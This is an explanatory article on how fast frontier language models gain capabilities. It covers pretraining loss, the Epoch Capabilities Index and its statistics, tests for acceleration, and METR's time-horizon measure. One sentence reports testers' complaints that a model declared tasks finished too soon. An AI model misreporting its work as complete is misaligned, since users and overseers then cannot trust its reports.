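# How fast frontier language models gain capabilities, and whether safety work keeps up

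## What counts as a model generation and a capability gain

A frontier model is a language model whose capability is at or near the best that any developer has reached at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released all the record-setting models of recent years, and each company presents its models in generations, with GPT-5 succeeding GPT-4 and Gemini 4 succeeding Gemini 3. The pace of progress is the capability gained on a stated scale per unit of time, so it depends on what one counts as a gain and which date one gives each model. Any figure "per generation" also depends on where one generation ends, which is largely a matter of convention.

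### How a model comes about

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. Developers then score it on text they held back from training. The score is the loss, or log-perplexity:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the scores of the company's models on its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of $e^{-0.99}$, or 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%. Although the difference is only three percentage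 points, Pachocki associates the first score with fluent conversation and the second with the ability to reason usefully in writing. He also reports that a later model, at about 0.76 (47%), began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a scoring rule or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the well-graded behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, code and behave like a helpful assistant, among other things. A reasoning model is one trained this way to work through a problem at length before it answers. Pretraining loss does not measure these gains. Pachocki concedes that written-out reasoning drastically raises capabilities but does not improve perplexity.

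Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A capability gain is a higher score on the same tasks under the same conditions. The conditions matter because a test never measures the model alone. It also measures the harness, the software that prompts the model, runs its tool calls, manages its memory and decides when it stops, along with any safeguards and other parts that developers add. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available only to organisations that Anthropic has approved. The two could well score very differently on a cybersecurity test without any difference in the capability of the underlying model.

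Some gains don't show up as a higher score. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it claimed that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional workflows, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The lower cost may matter more to a buyer than the higher score. A higher score can also come with a worse experience. Early testers of the same release complained of unproductive loops and of the model declaring tasks finished too soon (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

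### Three ways to draw the line

The easiest way to mark a generation is by version name, which anyone can look up, but companies can choose those names for marketing reasons. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, and that it replaced both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had introduced only on 1 October. These four models could count as one generation or four. Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, concluded that Google's practice of naming models after elements "makes no sense at all".

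A more reliable marker of a new generation is a new pretraining run, or a jump in training computation. For years, new model names coincided with such jumps. Each GPT release was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If that pattern had continued for the three steps from GPT-2 to GPT-5, training GPT-5 would have taken a million ($100^3$) times as much computation as training GPT-2, or about $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations. OpenAI did not train GPT-5 at that scale.

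Another option is to start a new generation wherever measured capability jumps, regardless of how the model was developed. This is closest to what most people care about. It requires a common scale, such as the index that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, and a chosen threshold for the size of the jump.

GPT-4.5 (February 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025) show how much the three markers can disagree. OpenAI's names make each model half a step up from the one before. The forum post *Notes and updates on GPT-5* estimates that compute increased about tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. GPT-5 then used less than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI judged in September 2025, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, that OpenAI had put its effort into the later training stages instead. The two steps were about equal in measured capability, at 11 and then 12 points on Epoch's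 index, though the first took almost two years and the second a little over five months.

Epoch's judgement covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch thinks the total computation used to develop GPT-5, including failed experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* infers from media reports that most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went to experiments, so counting only the final run can leave out a large share of the total. Judging GPT-5 by compute therefore gives different answers depending on whether one counts the final run or the whole programme.

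*Notes and updates on GPT-5* describes GPT-5 as a product release, made up of a family of models and a router that picks one for each prompt, and as "not a big step up from GPT-4". The first description is fair, but the second is hard to reconcile with Epoch's index, where GPT-5 scores 24 points above the original GPT-4. The disappointment probably comes from comparing GPT-5 with o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier and which scores only 2.5 points lower. When a company releases models more often, each model improves less on the one before, even if capabilities grow at the same rate over time.

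*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's base models, which have only been through pretraining. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Four years at the slower rate would lower it by 0.09, about as much as the single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Meanwhile, the record score on Epoch's index rose 30 points between GPT-4 and February 2026. OpenAI therefore produced several new generations in those years if judged by the index, but hardly one if judged by pretraining loss.

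Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, cites the same data as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more mundane explanation for the bend, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then, around March 2026, a model code-named Spud delivered the gains from two years of research all at once. gw offers this as the default hypothesis and doesn't claim to know. If it is right, a new pretraining generation began in the middle of the GPT-5 series, about half a year before OpenAI changed the number to 6.

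Pretraining loss is also hard to use as a marker across developers, because they train on different mixtures of data and test on different held-out text. Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan has since published, therefore can't simply be plotted on the same axis as OpenAI's. Plotting each model's score against its date is a better way to measure pace than counting generations. The developer's label is still fine for identifying a model, but not as a unit for calculating the rate of progress.

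### The line of releases

The dates from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 below follow Epoch AI's table of models, and so do the remarks about rank.

| Date | Release | Developer | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | Could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Could reason productively in writing |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | First rival to pass GPT-4, by a hair |
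| September 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini | OpenAI | First reasoning models; the full o1 came in December |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Chinese reasoning model, three points behind o1 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | Large pretraining run, no reasoning training |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Put Google first, for 16 days |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Less compute in the final run than GPT-4.5 |
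| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Put Google first again, for 23 days |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Opened the GPT-6 series |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new models in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the 9th. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon for the hardest projects and Gemini 4 Hydrogen for quick everyday work, followed on the 18th by Gemini 4 Neon. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Neon as frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on the 17th in two versions, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the version for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. SpaceXSI, the company behind Grok, began a limited trial of Grok 4.8, according to *AI scene heats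 up with Anthropic's Claude price cut and new models from Google and OpenAI*, a Japanese news digest from HeadTopics. These were the newest flagship models at the start of December.

According to the record scores in Epoch AI's table, the lead passed from one company to another nine times between March 2023 and June 2026, about once every four months. OpenAI lost it to Anthropic or Google four times and regained it each time, then lost it a fifth time to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

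Most of those changes were narrow. Epoch gives a 90% confidence interval for nearly every score, and in only one of the nine cases was the new leader clearly above the old leader's range. That was in September 2024, when o1-mini overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet by almost seven points. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but their intervals extended at least eight times that far on either side of the score. Overlap is a rough test, since the order can be fairly certain even when two intervals overlap slightly. Still, a company taking the lead is weak evidence about pace, and the steady rise in the record score is much better.

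### Released models and internal models

All these dates are release dates. Before release, a model already exists inside the company, often in several versions, and its developers may be using it for their own work. Even which version counts as the release can be unclear. Keverenge reports that OpenAI responded to complaints about GPT-6.2 by saying that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements to the model.

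A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it has little effect on the measured pace of progress, because it shifts the whole curve later without changing its slope. A changing delay distorts the slope. If a company finishes two models 24 months apart, and releases the first after six months and the second after three, the releases are only 21 months apart. Measuring by release dates would then overstate the pace by 14% (24/21). Competition that pushes developers to release sooner would therefore look like faster progress, at least for a while, and a long safety review would look like a slowdown.

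The other problem is that public data leaves out unreleased models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access to scores for unreleased models when it investigated how much Anthropic's AI systems speed up the company's research. Mowshowitz explains why these scores matter in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI). With public models only, one could argue that there was a single jump when the Mythos models arrived and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. He thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included, and he puts the recent rate at about 1.9 times the earlier one.

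In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a reader of the METR study, redrew the plot in several ways and came away less sure. A jump at Mythos plus a milder rise in the slope, to 1.63 times its earlier value, also fit the data quite well. dprkay also noticed that two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the recent trend of 29 points a year, that gap is $1.65/29$ of a year, or about three weeks of progress.

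The three-week lead is small, but dprkay takes these pairs to be different saved versions of the same pretrained model, so the figure puts no upper limit on how far ahead a company's best unreleased model might be. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic let METR publish very little of the underlying data. OpenAI's perplexity chart has a similar problem because it includes one internal model, which has no release date to plot. Cotra and colleagues left that model out of their fit.

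Outside observers therefore have late dates and an incomplete set of models, and must ask how fast capabilities are growing when measured on a sound scale with accurate dates. Some of that growth may come from the tools and outside services around a model, so it also matters how much they add. Another question is whether evaluation and safety work can keep up when the model that most needs checking may already be in use inside the company that built it.

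## Placing successive models on one scale

A benchmark result is usually the percentage of tasks a model solved, but the same gain in percentage points can reflect very different amounts of improvement. A ten-point gain removes less than a fifth of a model's failures if it starts at 45%, but two thirds of them if it starts at 85%. A model that goes from 1% to 3% gains only two points, though it has tripled its successes.

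The usual remedy is to convert each score to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On a log-odds scale, a score of 50% becomes 0, and each further unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The change of scale matters for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, because frontier models went from almost complete failure to almost complete success on it in sixteen months.

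| Date | Score | Successes per failure | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% | 0.03 | -3.48 |
| February 2026 | 84.6% | 5.5 | 1.70 |
| September 2026 | 95.0% | 19 | 2.94 |

The score rose by 81.6 percentage points in the nine months to February 2026 and by 10.4 points in the next seven months. In log-odds, the gains were 5.18 and 1.24. Monthly progress therefore fell to about a sixth of its earlier rate in percentage points, but only to about a third in log-odds. Both figures are uncertain because the harnesses differed and the 95.0% is OpenAI's own score for GPT-6 Astra.

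Converting scores to log-odds magnifies small errors near 0% and 100%. On a test of 100 tasks, one more correct answer adds 0.04 to the log-odds of a model at 50% but 0.23 to those of a model at 95%. The conversion also magnifies the effect of faulty tasks. If 3% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were unsolvable (a made-up figure), the highest possible score would be 97%, and measuring against that ceiling would raise the last gain from 1.24 to 1.94.

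Guessing distorts the lower end. A model that picks at random on a four-option test scores 25%, so a score of 40% reflects less ability than it seems to. For one of its indices, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for both limits before fitting anything:

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{p - \text{guessing rate}}{\text{maximum} - \text{guessing rate}}\right)$$

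With a guessing rate of 25% and a maximum of 100%, the 40% becomes 20%, and the log-odds drop from -0.41 to -1.39.

### One formula for many benchmarks

Log-odds make scores on one benchmark easier to compare, but Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. By then, the best models score too high for the test to distinguish them. A test easy enough to measure GPT-4 is too easy for GPT-6 Astra, so comparing models several years apart requires joining many benchmarks into a single scale.

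Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 38 benchmarks and 179 models. The work, which Google DeepMind funded, underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. It rests on one formula for the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

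$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Taking the log-odds of both sides gives

$$\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} = \alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)$$

so the index is the log-odds conversion again, except that each benchmark now has its own zero point and its own exchange rate into units of capability.

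Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model at 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, and a model at 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes an increase of $2\ln 4 = 2.77$ in log-odds, which is about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI ($2.77/0.21$) and about 35 on WeirdML ($2.77/0.08$). ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models of similar capability if both are close to its difficulty, while WeirdML separates models less sharply but over a much wider range.

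The benchmarks can share a scale because some models have taken several of them. Suppose models X and Z both scored 50%, but X took only an easy test and Z took only a hard one. Their scores alone give no way to compare them. Suppose also that a third model, Y, scored 80% on the easy test and 30% on the hard one, and that both tests have a slope of 0.1. Y's capability is then $\ln 4/0.1 = 13.9$ points above the difficulty of the easy test and 8.5 points below that of the hard test, so the hard test is 22.3 points harder. Because a score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the test's difficulty, Z is 22.3 points more capable than X.

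Nobody knows the slopes in advance, so one linking model isn't enough. Ho and colleagues left out every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Even so, their 1,324 scores fill only about a fifth of the grid of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. The search doesn't use release dates or training computation, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

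A joint scale is unreliable when few results connect the benchmarks it combines. Anthropic's own version of the index adds many internal benchmarks, but according to the online notes *Epoch AI*, so few results connect these to the public data that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

A single number can't capture everything a model is good at, and the prediction errors give an idea of how much it leaves out. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues found that the formula explained on average 81% of the variation between models. It did worse on some specialised tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, an image-based test of geographical knowledge. Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. The index is therefore better suited to tracking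 the frontier as a whole than to choosing a model for a particular job.

### Anchors and intervals

The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score. Doubling them all while halving the slopes also changes nothing. Researchers therefore have to choose the scale's zero and unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense language understanding, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

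Those two models are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. The paper's score of 1.60 for GPT-4 converts to 125, within a point of the 125.8 that Epoch calculated separately. The frontier's average rise of 0.55 units a year since 2023 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) is about 13 ECI points a year.

The published intervals have been calculated in more than one way. Ho and colleagues moved a model's capability away from its best-fit value until the fit became 5% worse, and used that distance as the error bar. This shows how tightly the data constrain a score, but it doesn't correspond to a stated probability. For a trend analysis in September 2026, Epoch AI resampled the index 500 times and refitted each time to see how much the results varied.

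The current method is Bayesian. Epoch AI begins with almost no assumption about where a model's capability lies and calculates how plausible each value is in light of the scores. The published ECI is the mean of those values, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The calculation allows for random variation in benchmark results, with a standard deviation of

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

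where $\mu$ is the expected score and $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's own noise level. If $\sigma_b$ is 0.1, results vary by about 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50% but by only 4.4 points around 95%. To enter the index, a model also needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because extreme scores carry little information about where a model stands.

The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed to define the scale. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to the anchors and tends to widen with distance from them. In Epoch AI's September table, GPT-5.1 is almost level with GPT-5, and its interval spans 2.3 points. The interval for Claude Fable 5, twelve points higher, spans 6.4 points, and the one for the original GPT-4 spans 9.3. The scores of the newest and oldest models are the most uncertain, although they matter most for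 measuring the long-run pace.

### The pace per generation

Epoch's scores are 125.8 for GPT-4, 150.0 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. Dividing each gain by the time between releases gives the pace of improvement.

| Step | Gain in ECI points | Time in years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 24.2 | 2.40 | 10 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 17 | 1.07 | 16 |

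The step to GPT-6 Astra was 30% smaller than the step to GPT-5, but it took so much less time that the rate of progress rose by almost 60%. Comparing only the sizes of the steps could suggest that progress had slowed.

The 60% is misleading too, because it averages over a period in which the pace varied widely. Epoch AI's table puts GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-4 Turbo, the record holder in April 2024, at 127.3, so the record rose only 1.5 points in thirteen months. It then rose 22.7 points in the sixteen months to GPT-5, or 17 points a year, slightly more than the 16 a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The pace did pick up, but comparing whole generations hides that this happened midway between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

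GPT-4's wide interval makes the pace more uncertain. In the same table, the interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7, so the gain to GPT-5 could be anywhere from 17 to 35 points, or 7 to 15 points a year. The September 2026 table has a narrower interval for GPT-4, which gives 8 to 12 points a year.

Scores also change between editions. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, all models and benchmarks are fitted together, so new results can shift the score of a model whose own results haven't changed. The shifts for record-setting models are mostly under a point. GPT-4 gained 0.4 points between the two tables and Gemini 3 Pro lost 0.9, although o3-pro lost 1.2. Shifts this small hardly affect a 24-point step, but they can change a close comparison. GPT-5's lead over o3-pro grew from 1.25 points in the older table to 2.5 in the newer one, while Gemini 3 Pro went from leading GPT-5.2 by two points to trailing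 it by a quarter of a point.

The same arithmetic shows how much progress on one benchmark can differ from progress on the index. Between May 2025 and February 2026, the log-odds on ARC-AGI-2 rose by 5.18 and the record ECI rose by about 9 points. From then until September 2026, the log-odds rose by only 1.24, while the record ECI rose by about 11 points. Progress therefore slowed sharply in 2026 on ARC-AGI-2 but not on the index.

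Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rose by about 0.6 units on their scale from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by about 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. To many users, the first step seemed larger. The researchers suggest this may be because more notable models were released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. They also caution that the early scores rest on sparse data.

### Testing for acceleration

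Acceleration means that the rate of improvement has increased. Scores that keep rising are not evidence of this, and neither is one unusually large jump. A common test is to fit the record scores with a single straight line, then with two lines that meet at a break, and check whether the improvement in fit justifies the extra complexity.

Epoch AI ran this test on data from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept only the 17 models that set a new record on release, tried 5,000 possible break dates and chose 8 April 2024, which left the smallest squared errors. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

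Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the comparison needs a penalty for complexity. Epoch used two standard criteria:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L, \qquad \text{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of data points and $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. Lower values of AIC and BIC are better. The single line has two parameters and the broken line has four. AIC is 48.8 for the single line and 43.6 for the broken line, which makes the broken line $e^{(48.8-43.6)/2} \approx 13.5$ times better supported. Under BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, it is 5.7 times better supported.

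Epoch AI then repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamples of the 17 records. The broken line scored better on AIC in 90% of them and on BIC in about 80%. A separate resampling of the whole dataset gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and put the break anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. The evidence for some acceleration is therefore fairly good, but the data don't establish that the pace doubled or that it changed in April.

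A test of this kind probably also finds breaks too easily. Trying thousands of dates gives the broken line more chances to fit random bumps than its four parameters suggest. Ho and colleagues measured how often this kind of error occurs with their own detector, which raises an alarm when the later slope is at least twice the earlier one. In simulations where the pace never changed, the detector raised a false alarm in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. In simulations where the pace doubled and the noise was moderate, it detected the change within two to three months.

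A 38% false-alarm rate leaves a lot of room for doubt. Suppose one thinks beforehand that there is a 20% chance of an acceleration, and that the detector would certainly catch it. After an alarm, the probability is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8\times 0.38} \approx 40\%$$

so it is still more likely than not that nothing has changed. On the actual record, Ho and colleagues found a speed-up of 1.95 times with a break in April 2024, just short of their threshold for an alarm. They recommend using the detector to flag periods for closer study, alongside other evidence.

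Prediction is a harder test because a flexible curve can follow past data closely and still forecast badly. The test involves fitting a curve to the early part of the record and comparing its predictions with later results. In April 2026, Epoch AI did this with eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. For the ECI, Epoch first fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and compared their predictions with later scores. It then added the next release, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the record. It judged the curves mainly by their typical error over the six months after the data used in each fit.

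The report found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four capability measures it covered: the ECI, METR's measurements of task length, and an index that Epoch built from mathematics benchmarks. The best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to all other models. The reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. But several curves with continuous acceleration did almost as well on individual measures, so the exact shape of the growth remains uncertain.

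The exception was an index that Epoch built from the second version of WeirdML, where a single straight line predicted best. On this benchmark, a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such work, which may be why progress there hasn't accelerated. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

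If developers start releasing models more often, the later part of the data has more points, which alone can look like faster progress. To correct for this, Epoch AI drew a straight line between successive record scores and used a value for every day, so that each month counted equally however many models came out in it. This was one of four ways it prepared the data, and the broad conclusions held under all four.

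With data up to the start of September 2026, Epoch AI put the pace at 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 for the non-reasoning models that set records between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. These figures are compatible with the earlier 15 and 8 because the two analyses divide the models differently. The earlier analysis split them by date and went back to 2021, so its slower period includes the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. When OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, the reasoning trend line began 4.7 points above the non-reasoning one, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace.

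GPT-6 Astra provided a small test of that trend. Epoch had downloaded its data on 1 September, two days before OpenAI released the model. The line for reasoning models predicted a score of 165.3 on the release date, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 167, which was well within the interval and 1.7 points above the line, or about six weeks ahead of the trend. Extending the line for non-reasoning models would have given about 145. The pace therefore appears to have increased around 2024 and then held roughly steady, with no sign of a second acceleration in Astra's score.

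### The scale has no natural unit

All these rates assume that one ECI point means the same amount of capability anywhere on the scale. The benchmark results don't guarantee this, because the spacing comes from the S-shaped curve in the formula, which Ho and colleagues chose partly for its simplicity. The results show quite reliably which of two models is better, but they are much weaker evidence of how much better it is.

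Ho and colleagues also tried a curve in which scores rise in a straight line from 0% to 100% and are flat beyond those limits. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the S-curve, and the two did about equally well in cross-validation. But the choice of curve changes how much a given gain counts. On ARC-AGI-2, the rise from 3.0% to 84.6% counts for 4.2 times as much as the rise from 84.6% to 95.0% with the S-curve, and 7.8 times as much with the straight line. The two curves nearly agree in the middle range, and most models score there on at least some benchmarks, so combining many benchmarks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

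A more drastic change of scale would make the acceleration look much larger. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. If capability were defined to double with every 5 ECI points, and GPT-4 had a value of 1, GPT-5 would score about 29 and GPT-6 Astra about 300. The models and their ranking would be the same, but the pace would be about 11.5 units a year up to GPT-5 and 255 afterwards, a 22-fold acceleration instead of a 1.6-fold one.

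Epoch AI accepts much of this. It says absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves and claims only that "in theory" a 10-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It also says that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the ECI. It still thinks relative changes in slope show whether progress is getting faster or slower.

For a sudden change, there is a mathematical argument in favour of that view. Let $g$ be any smooth, increasing function that converts ECI into some other measure of capability. The pace on the new scale is

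$$\frac{d}{dt}\,g(C(t)) = g'(C)\,\frac{dC}{dt}$$

$C$ has the same value immediately before and after a sharp break, so $g'(C)$ does too, and it cancels when we divide the later pace by the earlier one. If the pace really did jump by a factor of 1.85 at one moment in April 2024, it jumped by the same factor at that moment on every smooth scale.

The argument doesn't apply to gradual acceleration, because the right change of scale can turn any smooth rising curve into a straight line. The 90% interval for the date of the break in Epoch's data is seventeen months wide, so the data can't distinguish a sharp change from one spread over a year or more. A claim of gradual acceleration should therefore name the scale, and it is more convincing if it holds on several scales that people have independent reasons to care about.

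### Benchmarks chosen for current models

Even a sharp break in the index could come from a change in its benchmarks at the time. Benchmark designers usually choose tasks that current models can almost do, because a test that every model passes or fails is of little use. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. The benchmarks in the index therefore change as models improve. If new benchmarks increasingly test the skills that developers are working on, the index will rise faster even if progress on other skills has not changed.

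The fitting procedure can correct for a new benchmark that is harder or has a different slope, but not for one whose scores follow a differently shaped curve, or for skills that no benchmark covers. Its results also depend on arbitrary decisions about what counts as one benchmark. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without changing the questions.

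In one of two checks on the choice of benchmarks, they dropped a random share of the benchmarks and refitted the scale, 100 times over. The median pace was 0.54 units a year, almost identical to the original 0.55, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend on a few particular tests. But every random selection came from the same pool, so this check can't detect a bias shared across the whole pool.

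The researchers also checked for gaming by comparing benchmarks on which a leading developer had published a score with benchmarks on which none had, using only tests from 2024 or later. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the published group, or about two and a half months of progress at the average pace, but the difference was not statistically significant (average p-value 0.22). This is mildly reassuring, but publishing a score is a loose proxy for training towards a test, and 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

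Developers may publish only their best results. To partly correct for this, Epoch AI also runs its own evaluations and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. Epoch acknowledges that a developer can still train for particular benchmarks, and that the index would then overestimate the model's capabilities.

### When two indices agree

Supporters of the acceleration finding can also cite METR's data. Epoch AI notes that these data show a similar change, an acceleration of about 40% in October 2024. The 38 benchmarks in the original paper did not include METR's measurements, so the two results don't rely on the same scores. How much their agreement strengthens the finding depends on how independent the two measures are in other ways.

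The two measures cover many of the same models and lean towards work with clear right answers. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks are probably biased towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. A program can check the answers, which makes these tasks well suited to reinforcement learning. If developers began to train much harder on checkable tasks in 2024, both measures would show faster progress, even if models were improving no faster at work that is hard to grade. The agreement between the measures makes an error in either method less likely, but it is weak evidence about abilities that neither tests.

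The finding in Epoch's April report that three of four measures accelerated has the same weakness to a greater degree. The report's mathematics index draws on FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of a mathematics olympiad qualifying exam. The original paper also used all three, so the index partly repeats the evidence from the ECI. Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, and that the speed-up may be less general than the headline figures suggest. A long-running benchmark of work that no program can grade would be a much better test than another index built from coding and mathematics.

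## Measuring progress by the length of task a model can finish

METR, the nonprofit that investigated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, measures capability in working time, a more familiar unit than points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

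The two hours refer to how long the task takes a person, though people often take them to mean how long the model can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

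### From tasks to a horizon

*Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three collections of tasks to cover models from GPT-2 to those of 2025. The first has 66 short software tasks that each take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The second, RE-Bench, contains research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, contains other tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

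*The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the long tasks, in which the model has to write functions that match payments arriving from different time zones and in different currencies, without processing any payment twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts take 23 hours and 37 minutes on average. Like the rest of the suite, the task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

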